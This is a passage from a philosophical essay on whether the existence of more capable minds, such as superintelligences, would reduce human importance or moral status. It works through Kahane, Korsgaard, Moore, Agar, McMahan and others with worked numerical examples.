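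Still, most people would save a human before a mouse. Korsgaard suggests that some things may be better or worse for an animal with a more unified self, so a human might lose more by dying even though humans aren't more important. But a mind with a more unified self than ours might lose more by dying than we do, and the same reasoning would then favour saving that mind over a human.

### Moore, Sidgwick and Regan

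G. E. Moore thought that some things are good without being good for anyone. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he describes two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever will. One is as beautiful as the reader can imagine, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars. The other is a heap of filth. Moore suggests that it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we ought to produce it if we had the choice.

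Many people are drawn to Moore's view that a beautiful world is better than a filthy one even if no one ever sees either. But to compare the worlds, a reader has to picture them, and she may enjoy one picture more. She may also like to think of herself as someone who wouldn't create a filthy world. Both reactions bring an observer into a case that Moore designed to have none. On Korsgaard's view, neither world is better, because neither contains anyone for whom it could be better.

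Kahane quotes Moore's remark that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible", and thinks that even this may concede too much. If canyons have final value, so do trillions of canyons on planets that nobody will ever visit, and their combined value might far exceed that of every living creature. It would be very peculiar to answer the problem of evil by saying that this scenery outweighs our suffering. Kahane concludes either that canyons are valuable only as objects of contemplation or that no quantity of them could outweigh a sentient being. In his later *Ethics* (1912), Moore leaned towards the view that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some consciousness.

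Moore used his example against Henry Sidgwick, who had written in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. Sidgwick believed that only desirable states of consciousness are ultimately good. But he held that, from what he called the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than any other's, unless more good is likely to result in one case than in the other. He therefore adopted a standpoint much like the one Williams dismisses, while counting only what happens in conscious lives.

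Moore also argued that when I call something "my own good", I can only mean that the thing is good, or that it is good that I should have it. Donald Regan, who takes up Moore's neglected doctrines in *How to Be a Moorean* (2003), developed this argument in a later essay, *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?* Roughly, suppose that playing the cello is good for Anna. If this means only that she wants to play, or that playing suits her nature, then it is a fact about Anna, and her neighbour Ben can ask why it gives him any reason to care. If everyone has some reason to want Anna to play, her playing seems to be simply good, and "for Anna" only specifies where the good occurs. So "good for" appears to depend on "good" when it carries reasons for other people.

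Hurka (1987), in *‘Good’ and ‘Good for’*, likewise took plain "good" to be the clear notion. He understood it as what everyone ought morally to desire and pursue, and found "good for" ambiguous in four ways. In his later article *Against ‘Good For’*, he accepts descriptive uses of the phrase, such as saying that something fulfils a person's desire, but denies that it names a separate kind of value.

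These disputes may make less difference to which things count as valuable than one would expect. Rosati, who defends "good for" against Regan's challenge, notes his remark that on the best versions of the two theories, "good" and "good for" may apply to the same things. Someone could agree with Regan that "good" is the basic idea and still think, as Sidgwick did, that an unseen sunset has no value.

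Korsgaard replies to Ben that whenever he acts for a reason, he already treats his own ends as good absolutely. He expects others not to interfere without cause, so he must treat Anna's ends in the same way. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, thinks this conflates two claims. When I act for a reason, I do expect others to see that my action makes sense for anyone in a position like mine. It doesn't follow that they must regard my end as part of a shared good. Two people might each be tempted to take the other's poorly guarded belongings, and each can understand the other's temptation, but this gives neither a reason to help.

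The objection looks sound, at least if Korsgaard can rely only on what it is to act for reasons, and it limits the comfort that tethered value offers. The newcomers would be no more important than the doctor, but they might understand exactly why she wants to go on living, agree that it makes sense for her, and still see no reason to protect her.

### Comparing goods that belong to different beings

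Kahane argues that Williams confused the scope of an evaluation with the source of value. For Kahane, taking the cosmic standpoint means considering everything of value, wherever it is, not adopting the universe's own perspective. A woman who wonders which problems in her village deserve most attention can ask the same about her country, the planet, and the universe without changing her mind about where value comes from.

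Kahane also considers the reply that things are only important to or for someone. He answers that the cosmic standpoint only requires that we can compare the value that different things have or affect, which we could do even if everything good or bad were good or bad for some sentient being. He admits that such comparisons are difficult and often imprecise, but people make them all the time. For example, a triage nurse compares different patients' pain when sending someone with a crushed leg ahead of someone with a sprained ankle.

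So Williams was too quick to say that there can be no test of cosmic significance, but he can keep part of his conclusion. If value comes from attitudes, and stronger minds have different attitudes from ours, then they and we could each make a ranking that covers the whole universe. The doctor might rank differently in each, and simple subjectivism provides no third ranking to decide between them.

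The nurse compares what is at stake for her patients rather than ranking the patients themselves, and may well treat a burglar before a bishop. If goods are comparable, a stronger mind might have more at stake than a human does, but that wouldn't make it a more important being.

Korsgaard seems to need some comparisons of this kind herself, since she says that some things may be worse for an animal with a more unified self. But she rules out saying which of two states of affairs is better when the goods in them fall to different creatures. Saunders quotes her as accepting that neither of two scenarios can be better than the other if they contain entirely different creatures. He thinks our world is plainly better than one that contains a single blob-fish, and finds it worrying that she can't say so.

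Someone who doesn't share his feeling about the blob-fish can consider a more difficult case with two worlds, one containing only creatures in constant agony and the other containing different creatures, all flourishing. Korsgaard can say that the first world is terrible for everyone in it, and that this is a reason not to create it. But the principle Saunders quotes doesn't let her say that it is the worse world, and that is much harder to accept.

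### One life or five

An avalanche buries two huts, one with five people inside and the other with one. A doctor has time to dig out only one hut. Most people think she should save the five. This is easy to explain on an impersonal account, on which five deaths are worse than one.

Korsgaard accepts that her view blocks this reasoning. If we add your good to mine, the total isn't necessarily good for anybody. The only changes we can make in the name of the good are Pareto improvements, which leave someone better off and nobody worse off. Saving the five instead of the one is not a Pareto improvement, because the one dies. She acknowledges that some people find such consequences hard to accept.

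Her reason for accepting them is about compensation. If I put up with a small pain at the dentist's to avoid a great one later, I am better off overall. If someone sacrifices my pleasure for your greater one, Korsgaard points out, nobody is compensated, because I get only the loss and you made no sacrifice. In the same way, each person in the larger hut stands to lose one life, as does the person in the other hut, and nobody stands to lose five. The philosopher John Taurek reasoned similarly in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) and concluded that in such a case he would toss a coin.

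Korsgaard need not follow him. She distinguishes the question of which ends are good from the question of which actions are right, even though we have to answer them together, so she could hold that the doctor ought to save the five without holding that five deaths are a worse outcome. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have offered an argument that might help her. Suppose each hut has one person in it, so that their claims balance, and then a second person joins one of them. If the doctor still tosses a coin, she acts as she would have if he weren't there. To give his claim any weight, she must let it break the tie, and the same goes for a third, fourth and fifth person. This argument supports saving the five without adding up any goods. Michael Otsuka has objected that the newcomer breaks the tie only in combination with the person beside him, which looks like a way of adding their claims together.

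Korsgaard might instead weaken the principle that every good is good for someone, which rules out totals because a total may be good for no one. She could say that every good is made up of things that are good for someone, which allows totals. Every debt is owed to some creditor, yet we can add up a country's debts without supposing that anyone is owed the whole sum. Five deaths can then be worse than one, and the world of agony can be worse than the flourishing one, even though a world that nobody sees still has no value.

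The drawback is that whoever has the most at stake can then outweigh everybody else. The strict version implies that no number of mild headaches is worse than a death, and that no gain to a stronger mind, however large, makes the doctor's death a change for the better. If totals count, a large enough gain might. The stricter principle gives her more protection, but makes it harder to explain why she should dig out the five.

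The table compares the accounts on three of these cases. The first account concerns the source of value and the other two concern its form, so a person can combine a subjective account with either of those two.

| Case | Subjective account | Tethered account (Korsgaard's strict version) | Impersonal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone ever sees | The beautiful world is better if the person judging values it more, though she will never see it. | Neither is better, because neither contains anyone for whom it could be. | The early Moore prefers the beautiful world. If only conscious states are good, neither is better. |
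| The doctor can save one person or five | Five deaths are worse if the person judging cares more about losing five lives than one. | Five deaths are not a worse outcome, though she may still have a duty to save the five. | Five deaths are worse, other things being equal. |
| Whether a stronger mind is more important than a human | It depends on whose attitudes count, and humans and stronger minds may both be right by their own. | It is not, unless its good matters more from every point of view, including the human's. | It could be, if it has more of whatever is good. Power alone would not make it so. |

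## Whether human importance shrinks when other minds exist

A human life could keep all its value and still deserve less notice once there were other minds to notice. Kahane thinks this is what would happen. His argument in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* goes roughly like this:

1. A thing's intrinsic value does not change with its surroundings.
2. Its significance can change with them, because the attention it deserves also depends on what else of value is in view.
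3. Human lives have intrinsic value, and more of it than other life on Earth.
4. So if nothing beyond Earth has value, humans are immensely significant even from the cosmic standpoint.
5. If many other civilisations exist, they deserve attention too, and human significance falls.
6. It falls further if their achievements dwarf ours.

The first two steps rely on the distinction between value and significance, which pain illustrates. Someone alone in agony suffers as much in a vast empty hall as in a closet. But if she lies among rows of other sufferers, whoever comes in has to divide their attention among them. After a week among soldiers wounded in the American Civil War, Walt Whitman wrote to his mother that nothing he and she called trouble seemed worth talking about, though those troubles presumably hurt as much as they had the week before.

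Kahane thinks the size of the universe doesn't threaten our importance, because empty space contains nothing that competes with us for attention. A tragedy that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England, because England contains more events that matter, not because it covers more land.

Kahane concludes that people who fear for human importance in a godless universe have things backwards. A perfectly good God would compete with us for attention, while empty space does not, and even Satan would be far more significant than we are. Humans could be the most important thing in existence only if there is no God. A believer might answer that she never wanted to rank high, only to matter to God, and Kahane's argument doesn't rule that out.

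Nobody knows whether the fourth step or the fifth describes our situation. Fileva, in *Is it hubris to think we matter?*, points out that calling something less important than we thought usually implies that something else is more important. So far as we know, only the interests of other animals on Earth compete with ours. If we are alone, Kahane doesn't think we should be proud of it, since mattering more than cosmic dust and slightly more than apes is not very impressive. He thinks it would give us a heavy responsibility, because our extinction might end all value.

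The argument applies to humanity as a whole and much less to individuals. Kahane writes, adapting Sartre, that "insignificance is other people." Each of us already shares the planet with billions of others, so the valley doctor had almost no cosmic significance to lose.

But significance is always relative to some domain, and the doctor was one of the most important people in her valley. Minds on the far side of the galaxy would reduce humanity's cosmic significance, but they wouldn't reduce her importance in the valley unless they came and started treating her patients.

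### The share and the loss

Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, expresses Kahane's idea as a fraction, in which the significance of an event is its value divided by the value of everything in the universe. He rejects dividing by the size of the universe, because the torture of a child would then matter more in a universe the size of a bedroom than in one the size of a football field. If we divide by value, the torture has a significance of 1 when nothing else of moral concern is happening, and 1/10,000 when ten thousand children are being tortured.

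The second figure is a reasonable measure of how much this child stands out, but a poor measure of the reason to rescue her. Someone who can reach only this child has as strong a reason to stop the torture as he would if there were no others.

The human share of total value is different from the value lost if humans vanish. Let *v* be the value of human life and *V* the value of everything else. If these values can be added, the human share of the total is *v*/(*v* + *V*). The loss if humans vanish is the total with them minus the total without them, (*v* + *V*) − *V*, which is *v*. The table gives human life a value of 100, but its figures only illustrate the structure, because nobody knows how to measure such values.

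| Value elsewhere | Total value | Human share | Loss if humans vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, holds that a thing's importance in a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value there, compared with other things. He allows for reading that difference either as the value the thing brings about or as the value that would have been missing without it. He notes that if we are the only thing of value, we make the greatest possible difference on either reading. Once anything else has value, the two readings can give different answers about how important we are.

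In *Anybody Out There?*, Kahane says that if the universe is teeming with intelligent life, our extinction "just wouldn't be that much of a loss" on the large scale of things. That is true if he means the share of all value that would disappear. But if values simply add up, the amount lost would be the same as if we had been alone.

David Benatar, a philosopher known for his pessimism about human life, objects that something can have the most value without having much. The bowhead whale may live for two centuries or more, but even if nothing in the universe lives longer, that is very short on a cosmic timescale. Kahane answers that although a whale's lifespan is tiny next to the age of the universe, the value on Earth is equal to the value of the whole universe if we are alone.

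That is a good answer if importance is a share. But then a slug would be as important as anything can be if it were the only sentient creature anywhere. Its share of all value would be 100%, yet if we give it a value of 1, its death would be a loss of only 1. I think Benatar is right that we learn little from a large share about how much there is to care about, and Kahane is right that this is no objection to his own account of what stands out.

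The loss can also fall when others exist, if the value of the whole isn't the sum of the values of its parts. Kahane acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't always. Suppose that *n* similar civilisations are together worth 10√*n*. The first adds 10, the second about 4, and the hundredth about 0.5.

Human discoveries plausibly matter less if other minds have already made them. If ninety-nine civilisations have already worked out calculus, the hundredth may not add much. Kahane says that our own "footnote to a footnote to Plato" means more if thousands of other civilisations haven't already followed the same line of thought. The same reasoning is much less plausible for pain, since a toothache in the hundredth civilisation hurts as much as one in the first.

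Even here, a civilisation's share of the total value differs from the value lost if it disappears. A hundred such civilisations are worth 100 in total, so an equal share is 1, but losing any one of them reduces the total by only half that amount. The hundred separate losses add up to about 50, although losing all the civilisations together would remove the full 100. So even if losing any one of them would matter little, it doesn't follow that losing them all would matter little.

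Kahane also mentions views on which the value of a region is the *average* of the value it contains. These views have the stranger implication that the universe could be better if humans disappeared, even if nobody in it was better off. For example, if humans are worth 100 and nine other civilisations are worth 1,000 each, the average is 910, but without humans it would be 1,000. Most people would take this as a reason not to average.

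Measuring human importance as a share of total value also has a technical problem. If humans are worth 100 and some wretched planet is worth −100, the total is zero and the human share is undefined. One could ignore the minus sign, which would give each planet half of the importance. Measuring importance by how much value would be lost without humans avoids the problem, because the total would still fall by 100.

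Whether "importance" should follow the share or the loss depends on what we want to use it for. Someone writing a one-volume history of the universe would need something like the share to decide how many pages to give us, but someone deciding how hard to work to prevent human extinction needs the loss. A fire brigade that can reach only one burning house doesn't slow down because a thousand others are burning in another country. Even if it could reach them all, it would need to know what each hour of work would save, and it couldn't work that out from the share.

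Kahane might reply that significance is about what deserves our concern, and that our limited time and energy are only part of why we can't care about everything. In the middle of a terrible tragedy, a stain on your suit deserves no attention. But the stain seems trivial partly because the tragedy is in front of you. Terrible things happen somewhere every day, and nobody thinks it inappropriate to change out of a stained suit.

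The point is even clearer for aliens we could never meet. A commenter on Kahane's essay noted that because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, we could never reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away, even at the speed of light. The commenter asked whether something that can never affect us could still affect our importance. Such aliens could reduce our share, but it is hard to see how they could weaken anyone's reasons to keep humanity going.

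This also bears on Kahane's view that being alone in the universe would give our efforts to avert disaster a cosmic urgency, on top of the reasons we already have. But if values simply add up, our extinction removes 100 from the total whether or not anyone else exists. The extra urgency must then come from something else, possibly rarity.

### Whether rarity adds value

Kahane thinks that being alone in the universe would greatly increase our *extrinsic* value, just as the remains of a shattered antique statue are more precious if few others like it exist. The larger and emptier the universe is, he says, the more special we are. If other intelligent life exists, we lose much of this added value. For example, if 60 of our 100 units of value are intrinsic and 40 come from being the only intelligent life, our value in a crowded universe might be close to 60, and the loss if we vanished would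 be smaller too.

It is less clear whether rarity adds final value. The statue may be precious because it is the only surviving evidence of how its sculptor worked, and a second statue would show much the same. In that case rarity just follows the pattern of the 10√*n* example, and a second statue would add little to what we already have without making the first one worse.

The idea that rarity adds value also seems wrong when applied to individual people. If being rare made each person more valuable, a plague would make the survivors' lives worth more, and every birth would make everyone else's life worth slightly less. The idea is more attractive when applied to kinds. When a language has two speakers left, we have a special reason to want it to survive, but neither speaker's life is worth more for its own sake than anyone else's. Similarly, our rarity might make the existence of humans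 more important without making any particular human more valuable.

If other minds are very unlike ours, whether humans are still rare depends on how humans are described. A broken statue would become less precious if archaeologists dug up a thousand more in the same style, but not if they dug up a thousand bronze cooking pots. In a universe full of intelligent minds that never laugh or mourn, intelligence would be common, but humans would still be rare as beings that mourn their dead.

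Anything is unique if described narrowly enough, even a mug with a particular chip in its rim. So anyone who argues that humans matter because they are rare has to name a trait that is worth having apart from its rarity. Love and humour look like good candidates, unlike having ten fingers.

Kahane seems to prefer a broad description. He says that from the point of view of the universe it is good that beings like us exist, but not especially important that they are human. But in the later article, he imagines holding a toad and thinking that there is nothing remotely like it anywhere else. A galaxy full of brilliant machines would still contain no other toads. If the toad's uniqueness is part of what makes it precious, the existence of very different minds need not make it less precious, and the same is true of us.

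### Importance as causal impact

On a rival view, importance depends on how much effect one has. Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, compares humans on Kahane's account to a single diamond in a huge empty warehouse, then argues that Kahane has misdiagnosed the worry. In the passages Hughes quotes, Pascal, John Updike and the astronomer Carl Sagan write about how small we are and how briefly we exist, but none of them mentions other civilisations. If competition from other minds troubled them, one would expect them to mention it. Hughes adds that imagining a lifeless universe doesn't make him feel more important and, if anything, makes him feel less so.

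Hughes thinks that what troubles people is their lack of *causal* significance. A mass of warm, moist air can be significant because it turns a storm into a hurricane, even if the hurricane hits an uninhabited coast and makes nothing better or worse. We are insignificant in this sense because almost everything in the universe would carry on the same way without us. He thinks this may also explain why people who believed in a small universe with the Earth at its centre seldom felt insignificant, and why some people find comfort in allying themselves with an all-powerful God.

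If we could move distant stars and direct the course of the universe for our own purposes, he says, we would probably feel pleased with ourselves. Kahane replies that this example tacitly assumes we would be creating value, because our purposes would presumably include worthwhile things like settling other planets or making enormous works of art. He imagines instead a machine that can change the orbits of countless lifeless planets without making anything better or worse. Using it would be fun for a short time, but rolling billions of rocks across the universe is no less pointless than Sisyphus rolling one rock up a hill, if his work is pointless.

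Hughes notes that people often want power regardless of what they could do with it. Kahane answers that even the power-hungry want status or control over other people, not the ability to push rocks around.

Hughes and Kahane are partly answering different questions. Hughes may be right about what many people feel under the night sky, although his evidence is a few literary passages and his own reaction. Kahane's example of the planets is a strong argument that cosmic power isn't a kind of importance worth wanting. Hughes doesn't really disagree, since he thinks power is valuable only as a means. Friendship, justice and art don't depend on our controlling distant galaxies, so he regards despair over our lack of such power as a form of narcissism.

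Under a more plausible version of the causal view, something is significant only if it has far-reaching effects and makes a difference to value. Kahane attributes this version to Benatar and to the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Benatar argues that nothing we do on Earth has any effect beyond it. He concludes that we have no significant impact on the broader universe, and that life on Earth therefore has no significance beyond our planet.

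Kahane objects that "the broader universe" can mean either the rest of the universe or the universe as a whole, which includes us. We may have no effect on the rest, but a part can change the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. If a modestly pleasant life ends in a short period of extraordinary suffering, the suffering makes the life much worse overall, though it doesn't affect any of the earlier years. Similarly, if all value is on Earth, what we do here determines whether the universe is good or bad.

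Kahane also argues that if Max Brod had burned Kafka's manuscripts, as Kafka asked, Kafka would still have been an extraordinarily important writer, even though nobody would have known it. This is less convincing, because many people would call the burned novels *great* but keep the word "important" for books that influenced someone. Kahane grants that Kafka would have been less important without his readers.

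Lougheed reports in *Benatar and Metz on cosmic meaning and anti-natalism* that Benatar thinks our lives lack cosmic meaning because we will never affect the entire universe forever. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz replies that we shouldn't regret lacking a good that we could never have had. Trisel (2019), in *How Human Life Matters in the Universe*, thinks that we have already transcended some of our limits, and that an achievement like working out how life began would make human life more meaningful from the cosmic perspective. Even a mind that rearranged a thousand galaxies would fall short of Benatar's standard, so stronger minds might be no better off than we are.

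If importance does require causal impact, stronger minds can reduce our importance by doing more, but not merely by existing. Hughes says that our degree of causal influence is the same whether the universe is full of life or almost barren. A civilisation we never meet reduces our share of value just by existing, but on the causal view it doesn't reduce our importance until it acts on something we would otherwise have affected.

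Kahane concedes that if the universe is teeming with intelligent life, affecting others on a vast scale may be the only way for humans to be cosmically important. This brings the two accounts closer together. A small population can't make up much of the total value, but it might still change how things go for everyone else.

### Adding a superintelligence

Kahane's two articles are about gods, other civilisations and galaxies, and Hughes's essay doesn't discuss machines either. What follows extends their arguments to machines.

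Suppose first that a superintelligence feels nothing and has no final value. However powerful it becomes, all the final value is still in the lives of humans and other animals, so it doesn't dilute their importance. It could still be hugely important because of its effects. Kahane gives the example of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's death, which was bad in itself but owes nearly all its historical importance to the upheaval that followed.

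If the machine's medicine raises the value of human life from 100 to 300, losing the machine would remove 200 and losing the humans would remove all 300. These losses add up to 500, more than the total value of 300, because both include the 200 that depends on humans and the machine together. The losses therefore can't be treated as shares of a total. The machine's importance also doesn't imply that it has taken anything from us, just as the importance of a good harvest doesn't.

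If superintelligences do have final value, the table applies to them as it does to aliens. Unlike most aliens we might imagine, though, they could be copied very easily, so it matters whether duplicates count in full. Suppose there are a million copies, each worth 1 on its own, and human life is worth 100 in total. If we add everything up, the human share is about 0.01%. If the copies are so alike that together they are worth only the square root of their number, which is 1,000, the human share is about 9%. That is almost a thousand times larger, and philosophers have not settled how duplicates should count.

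Humans would also have made these minds. If the machines are worth 99,900 units of value and would never have existed without us, then a universe in which humans never evolved would lack all 100,000 units. If humans vanish after the machines can manage on their own, only 100 are lost. Kahane counts the value a thing brings about towards its importance, so building superintelligence might be the most important thing our species ever does. It might also be important in the way that Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination was, because of the war it helped set off.

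This is little comfort to anyone living beside the machines. Newton's mother was indispensable to his physics, but few people would say that she was as important to physics as he was. Kahane leaves open how to divide a difference in value among several causes. The fact that humans were indispensable in the past is also no reason to think that they still are.

The valley doctor's loss is of a different kind: her life is worth as much as before, but her work makes much less difference. Before the newcomers arrived, some of her patients would have died without her. Now the newcomers would treat those patients if she stayed at home, so almost nothing would be lost if she stopped working, whether or not the newcomers have any final value.

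Losing importance may be worth minding when we gained it through our own actions. Kahane argues in *Importance, Fame, And Death* that importance can be good for the person who has it, if it comes from a positive impact and reflects her own agency. A spy who changes the course of the Cold War might value this for its own sake, even if her handlers never learn who she is. By that standard, any importance we had from being alone in the universe wouldn't be worth much to any of us, because it would be an accident, unlike the importance a doctor earns through her work in a valley. Glasgow (2022), however, rejects the common view that being important makes a life exceptionally meaningful, in *The Ordinary Meaningful Life*.

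A smaller share does not mean, in any of these cases, that a human being's interests count for less. This is why Kahane distinguishes importance from moral status. In his view, Confucius and Napoleon were far more important than you or I, but we all have equal moral status.

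## Whether a more capable mind has a stronger moral claim

Napoleon had the same moral status as everyone else, and the natural explanation is that they were all persons. But a stronger mind might be something more than a person, in which case this explanation wouldn't apply to it.

Suppose the fire has broken out in the valley, and the neighbours can save either the doctor or one of the newcomers. Someone could tell them to save the newcomer for either of two reasons. She might think the newcomer has higher moral status, so that the same interest counts for more when it belongs to the newcomer. Or she might think a year of good life counts equally whoever lives it, but the newcomer has more good years to lose.

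Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary. On a view like Shelly Kagan's, which they cite, the weight of an interest is roughly its size multiplied by the status of whoever has it. If the doctor has a status of 1 and forty good years to lose, her claim weighs 40. A newcomer with a status of 3 and the same forty years has a claim of 120. A newcomer with the same status as the doctor but four thousand good years to lose has a claim of 4,000.

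### Personhood as a threshold

Allen Buchanan, in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubts that anything could have a higher moral status than a person. He understands a person in broadly Kantian terms, as a being that can act on reasons, answer to others for what it does and expect them to answer to it. He thinks all persons have the same status, however well they reason. Greatly improving a person's reasoning would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

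There is some reason to draw the line there. When we can reason with a being, we owe it things that we don't owe a sheep, such as an explanation when we restrict what it does. But someone who follows arguments twice as fast probably needs less explanation, and we don't owe her twice as much.

Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports an objection from Stan Husi. Rationality comes in degrees, so if there is a single threshold for moral status, a being can lose its status by losing a little rationality, while gaining any amount above the threshold makes no difference. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously. But some asymmetries of this kind are ordinary. A bridge that stops a metre short of the far bank is useless, and one that runs a hundred metres past it is no better for crossing the river. The width of the river explains that asymmetry.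 Buchanan needs a similar explanation for the threshold of moral status, and the best candidate is that a being either can take part in giving and answering reasons or can't.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, points out that a threshold can be weak. A language school might use a test to place students in introductory, intermediate or advanced Spanish. Moderate differences in ability don't affect which class a student joins, but large ones do. If personhood is like the intermediate class, all human beings could be equals even if a much more capable mind belonged in the advanced one. The equality we recognise among humans is therefore no evidence against a higher threshold, because nobody has yet met a mind far enough above the human range to test it.

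Buchanan also thinks of persons as inviolable, and it is hard to see how any status could be higher than that. McMahan (2009) replies that hardly anyone believes people are literally inviolable. An absolute ban on torture would forbid the mildest act that counts as torture, even to prevent a catastrophe, but allow an act that is only slightly less bad and doesn't count. He finds this arbitrary. He says most people really believe that it is permissible to sacrifice any individual for a good enough reason, and that sacrificing a human requires a far better reason than sacrificing a chicken.

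If inviolability comes in degrees, some beings could have more of it than we do. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent human only if this is the sole way to stop the wrongful killing of about a thousand others. It might then be permissible to kill one human to save 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 humans, or even 2,000.

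These numbers are less clear evidence about status than they seem, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. Nine hundred of them might then have more to lose than a thousand humans, even if everyone's interests counted equally. To test status alone, we would have to imagine supra-persons who live as long and as happily as we do but think better. We are much less tempted to change the number for them.

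McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely increasing the capacities we already have would not raise our moral status. But he says our powers now differ in kind from those of our animal ancestors, even if they grew out of them, and enhancing several capacities together might likewise produce new ones. That difference could matter as much as the one between us and animals. Buchanan doesn't rule this out, and warns against assuming that an idea is incoherent because we can't imagine it. But he is not convinced by talk of a higher threshold when nobody can say what it would be a threshold of.

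The view that humans have the highest moral status faces a further difficulty. Most people believe that humans with severe cognitive disabilities have the same status as everyone else, and that animals with similar or greater abilities have a lower one. If status depends on psychological capacities, it is hard to see how both beliefs could be true. If it depends on species, supra-persons might be a different species with a higher status than ours. McMahan thinks it would be odd if we had to settle their status by biological classification. One way to avoid these problems is to say that all sentient beings have the same status, but that some have more at stake than others. A superintelligence would then not outrank us, but we would not outrank sheep or other sentient animals either.

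### The argument from rocks, sheep and persons

Agar thinks we can have good evidence for a status above personhood without being able to describe it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rocks have zero moral status, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more.
2. The capacity for practical reasoning, on which a person's status depends, can improve without limit.
3. Since three statuses occur within the range of minds we know, it is unlikely that none occurs in the vast range above it.
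4. So there is probably a moral status higher than that of persons.

Agar admits that three cases are a small base, but he considers his argument stronger than the case for intelligent life on other planets, which starts from only one. But it is not obvious that he has three. He counts a rock's zero as a status because a person could face a choice between a rock and a cat, whereas nobody could make sense of an instruction to sacrifice the concept of roundness. Yet a rock has no interests, so it has no moral status at all, rather than a very low one. That leaves only one step from a lower status to a higher one, from sheep to persons, and people who give all sentient beings equal status deny that step too.

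Agar argues that practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no upper limit, whereas a speaker could in principle know English perfectly. Parts of practical reasoning, such as memory and planning, probably have no limit, but the basic ability to answer for one's actions may not be like this. If that ability gives persons their moral status, a mind could keep getting better at planning forever without coming any closer to another threshold of moral status.

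The inference to a further status is weaker still. In England, children become criminally responsible at ten and can vote at eighteen, but it doesn't follow that someone who lived to nine hundred would probably reach more such thresholds. That depends on why the existing thresholds are where they are. In the moral case, each came with a new kind of capacity: sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can also respond to arguments. If this is a pattern, it suggests that a third new kind of capacity might bring a third step, but not that more of the existing capacities would.

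Agar argues that we can't name the new capacity because, if we really understood a superior form of practical reasoning, we could do some of it ourselves, however haltingly, and would then qualify for the higher status. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which nobody really understands unless they could reproduce the main steps of the proof. But someone who could never follow the proof can still know what proving a theorem is and why it is worth doing. Similarly, we might be able to say what post-persons could do and why it mattered without being able to do it ourselves.

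He also thinks we should defer to sincere beings with better minds than ours. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians say so. But that equation has simple proofs, and mathematicians gain nothing when other people accept it. Aristotle was cleverer than almost everyone who has ever lived, and as far as anyone can tell he was sincere when he wrote that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate for themselves. A slave would have been foolish to trust him about slavery, even though his audience had good reason to trust him on logic.

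Agar notes that a lower-status being might see that creatures like it suffer more often than others without understanding why this was right. But it would see the same thing if the others were exploiting it. A higher status may well be possible, but a particular mind that claimed one would therefore have to give us a reason we could assess, and the induction doesn't include one.

### Losing rank or gaining a superior

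But if the newcomers do have a higher status, has the doctor's status gone down, or is there just a new rank above hers?

Agar's answer depends on why people may not use one another for gain. It may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town from a meltdown, but not to kill a few people in a medical experiment, however much everyone else would benefit. He considers two explanations of the rule against such experiments. Persons may have this protection because they can reason, in which case they keep it even if post-persons exist. Or they may have it because nobody involved has a higher status, in which case they lose it with respect to post-persons once post-persons exist.

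He favours the second explanation, because we already sacrifice lower beings to benefit higher ones. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we give rhesus monkeys diseases to study treatments for people. But these cases fit the first explanation equally well, since carrots can't feel and monkeys can't reason as persons do. The second explanation also has an odd consequence. Before persons existed, some ape presumably had the highest status on Earth, so it would have had the full protection persons now have. It would then have lost that protection when the first person was born, perhaps on another continent, though nothing about the ape had changed.

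The change seems milder on McMahan's numbers. After supra-persons arrive, someone may still kill one human to save other humans only if at least a thousand would be saved, but may kill one to save 900 supra-persons. The doctor is therefore less secure than she was, even though her protection against being killed for the sake of other humans is the same.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls the harm that worries Agar a "meta-harm". The doctor would be worse off because others could now permissibly harm her in more ways, even if they never did. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserve, and he fears they would find many uses for us that really were justified.

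Douglas accepts that post-persons are possible but denies that this makes it wrong to create them. Agar doubts that they would compensate us for our losses, because higher beings tend to put their own needs first: a monkey with Parkinson's disease would wait behind every human patient for a treatment developed through experiments on monkeys. But post-persons could compensate humans without treating them first. If their medicine cut a doctor's risk of dying this year from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, she could accept a one-in-a-million risk that they would justifiably sacrifice her and still be far safer overall. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also suggests that humans could become less immune to permissible harm without the overall distribution of immunity getting worse. That may be true, but the doctor would still be less immune herself.

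Equal status might protect ordinary humans less than they hope. Gray recounts Buchanan's analogy that people playing Bridge may leave out those who can only manage Go Fish, since they can't contribute to the game. Much more capable minds might likewise exclude ordinary humans from parts of civic life without denying their equal status.

Gray reverses the ranking. He expects enhanced beings to control their moods and pains directly, perhaps through devices in the brain, and he thinks status should rise with vulnerability, so beings that are harder to hurt would rank below us. This seems to confuse need with rank, which the triage nurse kept separate. But Gray is right that a more capable mind may need less from others. If the newcomer in the fire has a backup copy in the next village, the neighbours should obviously rescue the doctor.

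### Nozick's visitors and his monster

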